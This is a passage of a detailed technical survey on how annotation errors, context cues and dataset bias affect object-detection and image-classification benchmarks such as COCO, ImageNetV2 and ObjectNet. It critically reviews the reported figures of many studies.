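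The software then ran a detector on six versions of each candidate image, including flipped and rescaled ones, and averaged the boxes that agreed. It removed duplicates, checked doubtful boxes with a separate classifier and adjusted their edges using heatmaps. MJ-COCO has over 200,000 more annotations of small objects than COCO. Detectors trained on it did better than those trained on COCO, especially in Kim and colleagues' tests on carefully annotated datasets such as Sama-COCO, a manual re-annotation of COCO.

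That is good evidence that MJ-COCO is useful for training, but much weaker evidence that the added annotations are correct, because nobody checked them one by one. Using MJ-COCO to score detectors would also be partly circular, since a detector that made the same mistakes as the labelling software would get credit for them.

### When corrected annotations change the choice of detector

Correcting the annotations reverses the order of two detectors only if the lower-scoring one gains more than the other, or loses less, by a margin larger than the original lead. The first row below compares outline scores on COCO-ReM, and the others compare box scores on the annotations of Penquitt and colleagues.

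| Original leader and rival | Original lead | Leader's change | Rival's change | New lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTDet-L, Mask2Former | 0.3 | +5.4 | +6.7 | −1.0 |
| RT-DETR-L, YOLOv8-L | 0.7 | −5.2 | −3.9 | −0.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, YOLO-World | 2.6 | −4.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Grounding DINO, RT-DETR-L | 4.5 | −4.8 | −5.2 | 4.9 |

In these examples, the changes in the two detectors' scores differ by up to 3.3 points. A 5-point lead on COCO is therefore likely to remain after the annotations are corrected, but a lead of 1 or 2 points may not, especially between detectors of different kinds. When the lead is that small, both detectors are worth scoring on corrected annotations. COCO-ReM is better when precise outlines matter, and the newer annotations are better when the detector has to find every object in a crowd.

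Much larger reversals can happen when the new annotations follow a different rule about what to include. KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, has regions where the original annotators labelled nothing. Penquitt and colleagues annotated those regions too, which helped to raise the number of objects by 60%. RT-DETR-L's score fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while Grounding DINO's rose from 29.2 to 39.4, moving it from fourth place to first. RT-DETR-L had trained on KITTI's original annotations and had probably learned to ignore the distant cars they left out. This makes it the worse detector only for users who need to detect those cars.

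## Measuring reliance on surrounding objects and scenes in COCO

COCO's creators searched for photographs that showed two kinds of object together, so many of its objects often appear with particular others. In the 2014 training set, a person appears in 2,473 of the 2,511 photographs that show a skateboard, and an oven in 632 of the 1,082 that show a microwave. Correcting the annotations does not remove these pairings. Researchers test whether a model recognises the skateboard or infers it from the rider by comparing its results on photographs with and without a rider, or by editing photographs to separate the two.

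### How a companion becomes a cue

A multi-label classifier predicts which objects are in an image, but not where they are. It gives each class its own probability and learns from photographs labeled only with the classes they contain. These labels do not show which pixels belong to a skateboard, for example, so the classifier can use anything in the picture that helps predict "skateboard", including the rider.

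The absence of a person affects a classifier's answer about skateboards more than the presence of one. A person appears in 98.5% of skateboard photographs. If a person also appears in half of the photographs without a skateboard, the presence of a person only doubles the odds of a skateboard, while the absence of one divides them by about 33 (50% / 1.5%). A classifier that has learned these odds will tend to overlook a skateboard leaning against a wall with nobody in the photograph. As with the cheetah in the snow, relying on context in this way is reasonable when the object is a blurred shape but not when it is in plain view.

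### Finding the most biased pairs

In 2020, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context*, proposed a way to measure this (they are not the team behind COCO-ReM). They used COCO-Stuff, which adds 91 background categories such as road and ceiling to COCO's 80 object classes, and worked in four steps:

1. They trained ResNet-50 as a multi-label classifier on 80% of the training images and ran it on the other 20%.
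2. For each object b and possible companion z, they calculated how much the classifier's confidence depended on the companion, using the formula below.
3. For each object, they chose the companion with the highest bias, considering only those that appear in at least 20% of the object's images. They kept the 20 most biased pairs.
4. They scored each pair on two groups of test images. One group has the object without its companion, and the other has both. Each group also includes every test image without the object, to show how often the classifier reports it wrongly.

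bias(b, z) = (average probability of b in images with b and z) ÷ (average probability of b in images with b but not z)

If the classifier gives "microwave" an average probability of 0.60 when there is an oven and 0.30 when there is none, the bias is 2. The measured bias was 2.08 for microwaves and ovens, 7.36 for skateboards and people, and 339 for baseball gloves and people.

Singh and colleagues did not publish their code, so Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiment from the paper and emails with its authors. Eighteen of their 20 most biased objects matched the original results, but the values differed widely. The bias was 3.41 for skateboards and 31 for baseball gloves. Only 19 training photographs show a baseball glove without a person, so the 20% used for the calculation would have included about four of them. The formula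 is therefore useful for finding suspicious pairs, but not for comparing how strong the most extreme ones are.

### Scores with and without the companion

The table gives mean average precision over the 20 objects. Here it measures how well the classifier ranks images by the probability that they show the object, without using bounding boxes. Both teams used the 20 pairs from the original paper.

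| Training method | No companion, original | No companion, reproduction | Companion, original | Companion, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Separated regions | 26.4 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Split features | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Ten times the weight on images without the companion | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Images with the companion removed | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |

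The standard classifier's score is about 42 points lower without the companion, but this overstates the effect, because average precision depends on how many images show the object. Skis appear in 984 test images with a person and in only 9 without, and both groups include the same 39,511 images without skis. A classifier that found 80% of the skis in each group and wrongly reported skis in 40 other images would recognise skis equally well in both groups. Its precision would still be 95% in the group with people, with about 787 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and 15% in the group without people, with about 7 correct answers and the same 40 wrong ones.

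A fairer comparison uses objects that appear about equally often with and without their companion. Cups appear in 1,449 test images with a dining table and 1,514 without one, and the original classifier scored 68.1 with the table and 33.0 without it. Clocks appear in 835 images with a building and 840 without one, and the classifier scored 84.5 with the building and 49.6 without it. The score therefore still drops by about 35 points when the numbers of images are nearly equal.

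### What the correction gained and cost

Singh and colleagues tried two corrections. The first penalises the classifier when the regions it uses to recognise an object and its companion overlap. The second divides the 2,048 features that ResNet-50 computes for each image into two halves. When a training image shows an object without its companion, the classifier learns from only one half. The method replaces the other half with its recent average and gives these rare images extra weight. On all other images the classifier uses both halves, so it can still use the companion as a cue.

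Splitting the features raised the score without the companion by 4.3 points in the original study and 4.2 in the reproduction, and lowered the score with the companion by 0.2 points in both. Giving the rare images ten times the weight raised the score without the companion by at least as much, but lowered the score with it by about 5 points. The two studies differed sharply on the effect of removing the images with companions, which lowered the score with the companion to 28.7 in one study and 59.6 in the other. In the reproduction, this simple method had the best score without the companion.

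In both studies, the entire average gain from splitting the features comes from six kinds of sports equipment paired with "person": skis, snowboards, skateboards, tennis rackets, baseball gloves and sports balls. The score for skateboards without people rose from 14.8 to 34.4 in the original study and from 21.1 to 42.0 in the reproduction. Scores for the other 14 objects fell slightly on average, and the score for cups without a dining table fell from 33.0 to 27.4. Together, the six sports classes have only 118 test photographs without a person. The reproduction used the same photographs, so it confirms that the method works as described but adds no evidence from other images.

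Kim and colleagues also looked at individual results for the 24 test photographs of skateboards without people. The corrected classifier recognised one that the standard classifier had missed, and both missed 11. The standard classifier therefore recognised the other 12, half of the total, even though its score was only 21.1. The score doubled mostly because the corrected classifier ranked these photographs higher rather than because it recognised more of them.

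The UnRel dataset, which shows unusual combinations such as a dog riding a bike, provides some separate evidence. Both teams tested their COCO-trained classifiers on its images of skateboards, cars and buses. Splitting the features raised the score from 42.0 to 52.1 in the original study and from 43.0 to 49.9 in the reproduction. But the method needs careful tuning. Without the extra weight on rare images, it scored 23.6 on COCO images of objects without their usual companions, slightly below the standard classifier.

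### Other differences between the two groups

Photographs without the companion also differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues point out that viewpoints vary more in COCO's photographs of skateboards without people than in those with people. Some of the objects their corrected classifier missed were small or badly lit. Clocks on buildings are probably often large tower clocks, whereas many of the others are small clocks on indoor walls, so size may explain some of the 35-point drop for clocks. COCO's outlines make it possible to compare only objects of similar size, which would remove that explanation.

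Missing annotations can also put photographs in the wrong group. Lin and colleagues estimated that COCO's annotators would overlook an easily noticed category in at most about 0.4% of images. Even at that rate, about ten of the 38 skateboard training photographs recorded as having no person would show one. A test group with the same fault would be too easy, so the test would understate how much the classifier relies on people.

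When annotators miss the object itself, the error has the opposite effect. If a classifier finds an unannotated pair of skis, the detection is counted as a false positive, which lowers the score far more in a group with 9 true examples than in one with 984. Groups this small are easy to check by eye, and anyone who reports a score on them should check them.

### Pasting an object into another scene

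Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested whether detectors rely on surrounding objects even though they learn from boxes that show where each object is. In *The Elephant in the Room*, they cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them into others. In their best-known example, they moved an elephant around a living room. The detector missed it in many positions and called it a chair in one. The results for other objects also changed, even for some that the elephant did not touch. The detector no longer found a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

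For a more systematic test, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. At each position, they compared the detector's boxes with those from the unedited image:

match = (total IoU of matching boxes) ÷ (the larger of the number of boxes before pasting and the number after, minus one for the pasted object)

If the detector originally found four objects and then loses one, the match is at most 0.75. The match fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of all positions, but at only 4.5% of positions where the pasted object covered none of the others. It fell below 0.95 at 53.7% and 9.0% of these positions, respectively. Most of the disruption therefore came from the pasted object covering other objects, though some occurred without any overlap.

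Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that detectors mix an object's features with those of its surroundings. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box did not change the label, but also blanking the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat changed it to "cat". The objects pasted into the images had abrupt edges unlike those in ordinary photographs, which may have caused some of the errors.

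### Changing the scene behind an object

In *ContextShift* (June 2026), Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar separate the scene from the object more carefully. They edited COCO's validation images and tested five detectors. For the main experiment, they took 1,079 images, each with a single annotated object from one of 30 classes, and replaced the backgrounds with photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes. They used only backgrounds in which a detector had found no objects.

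They measured how well an object o fits a scene s with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance:

NPMI = log₂[P(o, s) ÷ (P(o) × P(s))] ÷ −log₂ P(o, s)

If an object appears in 2% of images, a scene in 1%, and both together in 0.5%, they occur together 25 times as often as chance predicts. Their NPMI is 4.64 ÷ 7.64, or 0.61. An NPMI of zero means the two are unrelated, and a negative value means they rarely occur together. A pizza has an NPMI of 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

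The next table shows how the detectors' results changed. The first column gives AP at the 0.50 overlap threshold as a share of its value on the unedited images, averaged over the range of NPMI. The other columns count boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25.

| Detector | AP kept | Missed objects | False positives | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −61% | −44% |
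| D-FINE | 87% | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | 78% | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26 | 93% | +159% | −48% | −36% |

All five detectors missed more objects, but the percentage increases do not show which detector did worst. A detector that missed 5 objects in 100 would miss 16 after an increase of 227%, while one that missed 20 would miss 38 after an increase of 90%. False positives fell partly because COCO's own backgrounds contain unannotated objects, which count as false positives when a detector finds them, while the replacement backgrounds were chosen to contain none.

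To see why detectors missed objects, Zlotnikov and colleagues checked whether the detectors had proposed any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, at any confidence. The share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5% in the fifth of the images where object and scene fitted worst, by 3.6% in the middle fifth and by 9.9% in the best-fitting fifth. The average confidence of the remaining boxes changed by at most about 3%. Lowering the confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the missed objects. Pasting alone does not explain the differences between the fifths, because all of these images contain pasted objects, but the fifths may contain different mixes of classes.

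Surprisingly, detection is worse in the most typical scenes than in neutral ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of lighting, scale and arrangement for typical scenes, and that pasted objects fall outside it. They found a similar pattern in unedited COCO images, where AP was 6 to 14% lower in the best-fitting fifth than in the middle fifth, and 23 to 35% lower in the worst-fitting fifth. But the unedited fifths contain different objects. Books in a library, for example, fit their scene well but are also small, crowded and often unannotated, which could lower AP even if detectors had not learned such a narrow range.

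Detectors performed much better with plain backgrounds. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced everything except the annotated objects with a solid colour in nearly all the validation images, the detectors kept 95% of their AP on average. This shows that detectors can work without most of the scene. It does not show that they can work without the other annotated objects, because those stayed in the image. A skateboard, for example, still had its rider.

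Adding about 11,000 edited images to YOLO's training set raised AP on unedited images slightly, by 1.1 to 2.6%, and reduced missed objects by 9 to 21%, depending on the kind of edit. The retrained detectors also produced 22 to 36% more boxes at the same confidence threshold. Some of the reduction in missed objects may therefore come from the extra boxes, which lowering the threshold would also have produced.

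### Describing objects that are not there

Surrounding objects can also lead a model to report objects that are absent. A captioning model writes a description one word at a time, choosing each word based on the picture and the words so far. Its training captions make "surfboard" a likely continuation of "a man on a beach with a", whatever the man is holding. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2022) shows a photograph of a man on a beach with a clock. One model described him with a surfboard and another with a frisbee.

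They tried to weaken these associations by first giving the model a list of the objects that a detector had found. They then swapped objects in the training captions and in the lists, turning "a person is playing with a dog" into "a fork is playing with a dog". In the most effective version, they kept count of the object pairs and favoured those that had been rare so far.

The results below give the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, for two captioning models tested on 5,000 COCO images.

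| Training | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| With a list of detected objects | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| With the list and swapped objects | 5.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the list of objects, although Biten and colleagues call co-occurrence the main cause of these errors. For UpDown, swapping the objects removed only another 0.5 points, or about 25 captions. With perfectly accurate lists at test time, swapping reduced the rate more, from 4.5% to 3.6% for UpDown and from 4.4% to 2.7% for AoA. Pairs of objects that rarely occur together in COCO did cause more errors, and the standard UpDown model's rate on images with such pairs was 12.0%.

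### Asking multimodal language models about objects

Newer models can answer questions in addition to writing captions, so researchers can test one object at a time. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Seeing What's Not There* using SpurLens, the method that linked reeds to "tench". SpuriVerse, also from 2025, is another test of vision-language models' reliance on spurious cues.

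The researchers ask GPT-4 to suggest cues for an object, such as a road for a fire hydrant, then use further questions to remove anything that is part of the object or almost always present. The detector OWLv2 ranks the images by each cue, and the researchers discard cues that it cannot identify reliably. The model under test then answers three versions of the question "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" for the 100 images at each end of the ranking for COCO, or the 50 at each end for Hard ImageNet. The gap is the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two ends, and SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap.

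The researchers measured recognition on images that contain the object and false reports on images that don't. The next table shows recognition, averaged over classes. As a control, they also shuffled the images 16 times and kept the largest gap.

| Model | COCO, strong cue | COCO, weak cue | COCO gap | Gap from random orders | Hard ImageNet gap | Gap from random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
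| Qwen2-VL | 94.5% | 81.5% | 12.9 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 94.8% | 82.0% | 12.9 | 8.6 | 13.7 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.3% | 81.5% | 13.7 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 69.7% | 17.9 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

Random orders produce gaps of 8 to 11 points on COCO, because picking the largest of several differences inflates the gap even when the differences are due to chance. Only 4 to 7 points of each COCO gap exceed this control, and SpurLens often has more than 16 cues to choose from. For Hard ImageNet, the ranking already published with the dataset gives a better estimate because it involves no such choice. With that ranking the gaps are 5.8 to 12.1 points, so the models do rely on the cues, though less than the largest figures suggest. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

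As in the tests of classifiers, the object can also be small or partly hidden in images where the cue is weak. For example, a photograph without a road may show the hydrant from further away or only part of it. SpurLens does not control for these differences.

To measure false reports on COCO, Hosseini and colleagues used images of related objects. COCO sorts its classes into broad groups, such as vehicles and furniture. For each object, they searched images of other objects in its group that did not contain it. They left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO's annotators had often overlooked them, so a correct "yes" would have counted as a false report. In a second test, they compared random images from the same group with images from other groups, without choosing a cue.

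| Model | Strong cue | Weak cue | Same group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 11.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 16.1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 20.4% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.5% |

False reports were five to nine times as common with a strong cue. Chance explains less of this difference than it does for recognition. If a model wrongly answered "yes" 3% of the time regardless of the cue, the largest of 32 differences would be about 5 points, but the measured differences are 9 to 18 points. The second test avoids the problem of choosing a cue, and false reports were still at least three times as common in images from the same group. Some of these false reports may come from confusing similar objects, such as a couch and a chair, rather than from guessing based on the surroundings.

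### Whether prompting helps

Hosseini and colleagues also tried changing the question. They measured recognition on Hard ImageNet and false reports on Spurious ImageNet, the set of photographs that show a cue without its object, so the results do not cover COCO. These are the figures for LLaVA:

| Prompt | Recognised, strong cue | Recognised, weak cue | False reports, cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
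| Ordinary question | 91.4% | 85.2% | 12.5% |
| Majority answer to three versions | 92.4% | 86.4% | 11.0% |
| Warning about misleading backgrounds | 99.2% | 91.2% | 24.6% |
| Description of the image first | 89.3% | 72.0% | 5.6% |

The warning made LLaVA more likely to answer "yes" whether or not the object was there, and describing the image first made it less likely to do so. Taking the majority answer slightly increased recognition and reduced false reports for all three models tested. But it hardly changed the effect of the cue. The recognition gap fell from 6.2 points to 6.0 for LLaVA and from 10.4 to 9.8 for Llama.

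The reason may be that the bias arises before the model processes the question. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's image encoder, without the language model. On Hard ImageNet, these classifiers had a recognition gap of about 6 points, similar to the full model's.

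## Comparing accuracy on newly collected images

The most direct check of a benchmark score is to run the same model on photographs collected by other people. If accuracy falls, the model may have relied on cues that the new photographs lack, such as the rider on a skateboard. But the new photographs may also show objects that are harder to recognise or have worse labels, and the fall alone does not show which of these caused it.

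### Telling datasets apart

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, including ImageNet, and trained a simple classifier to name the dataset an image came from. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. The datasets still differed when the images were cropped to a single kind of object. On cars from five datasets, the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, while Caltech-101, an older collection, mostly showed cars from the side.

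Torralba and Efros suggest four reasons why datasets differ. Selection bias comes from where the collectors looked, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search. Capture bias arises because photographers tend to take pictures of a given object in similar ways. Label bias arises when annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". Negative set bias concerns the images that do not show the object. For example, a car detector trained without images of buses has not been trained to tell buses from cars.

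They also trained car and person recognisers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. The table gives the average precision for the combinations that involve ImageNet.

| Task | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on the others | Trained on the others, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying cars | 57.4 | 34.4 | 29.4 |
| Detecting cars | 60.7 | 49.9 | 38.2 |
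| Classifying people | 20.7 | 33.9 | 13.1 |
| Detecting people | 59.6 | 50.4 | 38.4 |

The ImageNet-trained person classifier did better on average on the other five datasets than on ImageNet, because two of the five were very easy. It scored 76.7 on Caltech-101 but at most 11.8 on the three hardest. The difference between a model's scores on two test sets therefore reflects both the model's weaknesses and the difficulty of the images. The last column avoids this by keeping the test images the same and changing only the training set. All four scores in that column are 8 to 28 points lower than with training on ImageNet. The methods predate modern neural networks, so the sizes of these drops don't apply to current models.

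### Image resolution as a giveaway

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing test with much larger collections and a modern network. After training on a million images from each of three web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp), the network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. With ImageNet in place of DataComp, it reached 92.7%. As a control, Liu and He drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection. A network could tell these apart only by memorising individual images, so random sampling does not explain the differences between the real collections.

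But those differences may lie in the images' original resolution rather than in what they show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noted that 20 experts had scored only 45.4% on the same task, while a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. They found that the collections differ in original resolution, and that resizing all images to a common size leaves faint traces of it that networks can detect. Even when given computer-generated patterns with no recognisable content, networks could tell the datasets apart well.

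To compare content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou ran the images through DINOv2, whose training makes it fairly insensitive to resolution. They then grouped the images into as many clusters as there were datasets, without using the dataset labels. The clusters matched the datasets barely better than chance.

This is good evidence that the guessing test exaggerates differences in content, but the clustering probably understates them. Suppose one collection contains only dogs and the other only cats, with half of each photographed indoors and half outdoors. If the software separates indoor from outdoor pictures, its clusters will match the collections no better than chance, even though the animal in each picture shows which collection it came from. A classifier trained to name the dataset from DINOv2's features would be a fairer test of content.

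Someone has to collect new images and label them with the benchmark's classes to measure how much accuracy a model loses on them, because neither kind of test measures that loss.

### ImageNetV2

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period and showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 images for one class at a time, with some original validation images mixed in. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who picked it as showing the class. For each class, Recht and colleagues chose ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the original images, then removed wrong labels by hand.

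Every model they tested did worse on the 10,000 new images, mostly by 11 to 14 points:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 points |
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

Recht and colleagues divide the fall into three parts:

fall = (accuracy on the old test set − accuracy on all images of the old kind) + (accuracy on all images of the old kind − accuracy on all images of the new kind) + (accuracy on all images of the new kind − accuracy on the new test set)

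The first part of the accuracy difference is overfitting to the test set. Researchers had spent years choosing designs that scored well on the same 50,000 validation images, and some of those designs may have suited only those images. The second part is distribution shift. The third is chance, which can account for about 1 percentage point either way with 10,000 images.

If overfitting had grown over the years, newer networks should have lost more accuracy than older ones. They lost slightly less. For models with ImageNet accuracies from 21% to 83%, the new score is roughly

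new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a model with 70% on ImageNet would get about 57.5% on ImageNetV2, and one with 80% would get 68.6%. Recht and colleagues conclude that overfitting is an unlikely explanation, though they cannot rule out a constant amount that affects all models equally.

The smaller losses of newer networks are weaker evidence against overfitting than they seem. Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model in which every image has a difficulty, every network has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer follows a cumulative normal curve of skill minus difficulty. Their model justifies converting accuracies to standard deviations of the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale AlexNet falls by 0.31 and PNASNet by 0.36. A network that gets most images right has fewer borderline cases to lose, so the same increase in difficulty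 lowers its accuracy by fewer percentage points. If PNASNet had fallen by only 0.31, it would have scored almost 74% instead of 72.2%. The gap of about 1.5 points could be overfitting that older networks did not have, but sampling error alone could also produce it.

Most of the fall must therefore come from the images. Recht and colleagues made two further versions of the test set from the same pool of candidates, changing only the rule for choosing among them:

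| Rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changes accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and similarly weak ones. Accuracy falls sharply on the first version, even though it should be as easy as ImageNet, since its images had a slightly higher selection frequency than the original images, which had 0.71 in the same experiment.

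### Noise in choosing the images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the images had been matched inaccurately because ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that 90% of all workers would pick a clear image and 60% would pick an unclear one. Of 500 Flickr candidates for a class, 400 are unclear because nobody has filtered them yet, compared with 100 of 500 ImageNet images. A clear image has a 19% chance of getting exactly eight votes out of ten, and an unclear one has a 12% chance. Among images with eight votes, about 71% of those from Flickr would then be unclear, compared with 14% of those from ImageNet. Matching the two sets by votes would give the new test set far too many unclear images, even though the recorded frequencies agree.

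Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were less clear. Using fewer workers made the problem worse. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

They then estimated how well models would have done on ImageNetV2 if its selection frequencies had matched ImageNet's:

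adjusted accuracy = Σ (accuracy on ImageNetV2 images that k of 40 workers picked) × (share of ImageNet images that k of 40 workers picked)

The sum runs over every k from 0 to 40. Forty votes still give a noisy measurement, so Engstrom and colleagues tried two corrections. The jackknife estimates the remaining noise by leaving out one worker at a time. The other method fits smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and to accuracy at each frequency.

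| Method | Remaining fall |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Adjusted with 40 votes per image | 5.7 points |
| Also corrected with the jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Also corrected with fitted curves | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

Engstrom and colleagues prefer the last estimate, in which noise in choosing the images accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. This estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curves, but the simple adjustment, which already removes half of the drop in accuracy, does not.

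### Images with several valid labels

A model can also lose points on new images by naming an object that the label leaves out. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues relabelled ImageNetV2 to find out how often this can happen (*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, 2024). For each image, two of 14 annotators chose the classes that applied from 20 suggested by EVA-02. A more experienced annotator reviewed the image if the two disagreed or left out the original label, which happened for 6,425 of the 10,000 images. After this review, 47.88% of the images had at least two labels.

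In a second study, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues scored 315 ImageNet-trained models on both test sets, using the ReaL labels for ImageNet and their own labels for ImageNetV2. With one label per image, the models' accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, it was 0 to 11 points lower, and 78 of the models lost less than 1 point. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the well-known drop comes largely from the scoring, and that models do equally well or even better on ImageNetV2.

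The comparison does not support such a strong conclusion, because different teams labeled the two sets of images in different ways. ReaL lists several classes for only 16% of the images it labels, partly because its raters never saw about half of the validation images and had fewer suggestions to choose from. It is easier to score well on a test set that accepts more labels per image, so some of the gap would have closed even if the photographs in both sets had contained the same number of objects on average.

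Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, provide a fairer comparison because the same people labelled images from both test sets. According to Anzaku and colleagues, Shankar's team found more than one valid label in 30.0% of a sample from ImageNet and 34.4% of a sample from ImageNetV2. Each sample had 1,000 images, so the difference of 4.4 points has a standard error of about 2. Even if a model got all the extra multi-label images wrong and would otherwise have got them all right, its accuracy would fall by only 4.4 points. If it scored 20 points lower on multi-label images than on others, the extra ones would account for less than 1 point of the accuracy gap between the test sets. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that models score much worse on multi-label images than on others under the original labels, but about as well when the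 label of any object in the image counts as correct. This effect lowers accuracy on both test sets, so it can widen the gap only through the difference in their multi-label rates.

Anzaku and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, which counts how many of an image's valid labels a model ranks at the top. For an image with three labels, it checks the model's three most probable classes. On this measure the models lose only 0 to 6 points. However, it gives equal weight to each group of images with the same number of labels, so the 161 ImageNet images with five labels count as much as the 39,394 with one. The gap therefore no longer shows how much of the original fall comes from missing labels. The published formula also doesn't match the reported scores. It averages over all 1,000 classes, including the many that a model correctly leaves out, so even a model that got all nine labels of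 an image wrong would score 98.2%. The ten best models in one of the study's tests score between 67% and 75%, so the researchers must have calculated something else.

### What remains unexplained

The two effects probably overlap, so subtracting both from the 11.7 points would be wrong. A worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures for computer mice is more likely to skip a photograph of a cluttered desk than a close-up of a mouse. The desk photograph then has both a low selection frequency and several valid labels, so subtracting both effects would count it twice. Separating the effects would require images from both test sets that match in selection frequency and number of labels, all labelled by one team.

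The best evidence that part of the accuracy drop remains unexplained comes from comparing models with people. Shankar and colleagues had five trained people label 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2 with every class that applied, then measured how accurately people and models classified images. They found that people were equally accurate on both test sets, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2, the newer set. On the 590 classes of objects rather than animals, human accuracy was 4 points above the best model's on ImageNet and 11 points above it on ImageNetV2. Missing labels cannot easily explain this, since the same people had labelled both sets.

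Shankar and colleagues' result is also consistent with the finding that ImageNetV2's images are less clear. Mechanical Turk workers glanced at a grid of images, whereas Shankar and colleagues' labellers had trained for the task. The new images seem to be harder to recognise at a glance but not for someone who looks closely. Noise in choosing the images explains how they got into the test set, but the models' mistakes on them still count as failures, because careful people could recognise what the images show.

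### ObjectNet and ImageNet-A

Whereas ImageNetV2 tried to reproduce ImageNet's collection process, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately changed it for ObjectNet in 2019. They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, and told them which room to use, which way to turn the object and where to hold the camera. This broke the usual links between objects and backgrounds, so that an oven glove might lie on a bed. About a third of ObjectNet's 313 classes also exist in ImageNet, and on those, the classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

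In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji drew boxes around the objects and gave the classifiers only the contents. This recovered about 10 to 15 points of the accuracy loss that Barbu and colleagues had reported. Janouskova and colleagues found a similar effect with ConvNeXt, where isolating the object recovered about a quarter of the accuracy difference between ImageNet and ObjectNet. Much of the remaining difference may come from unusual angles, such as a chair lying on its side, though the two test sets also cover different classes.

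Newer models do much better. In their study of label errors, Volkov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g on the 18,574 ObjectNet images in classes shared with ImageNet. The two models agreed on 11,916 images, and their answer matched the label for 91% of these. Each model's accuracy on the full set was therefore at least about 58%.

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, so a low score on it does not mean that a model would do badly on a random new photograph. Choosing images in this way also increases the share with wrong labels, unless someone removes them by hand. Suppose that 1% of the candidate images are mislabelled, and that a classifier's predictions never match the wrong labels and are incorrect for 20% of the other images. Almost 5% of the images counted as errors would then be mislabelled.

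### COCO-O for detectors

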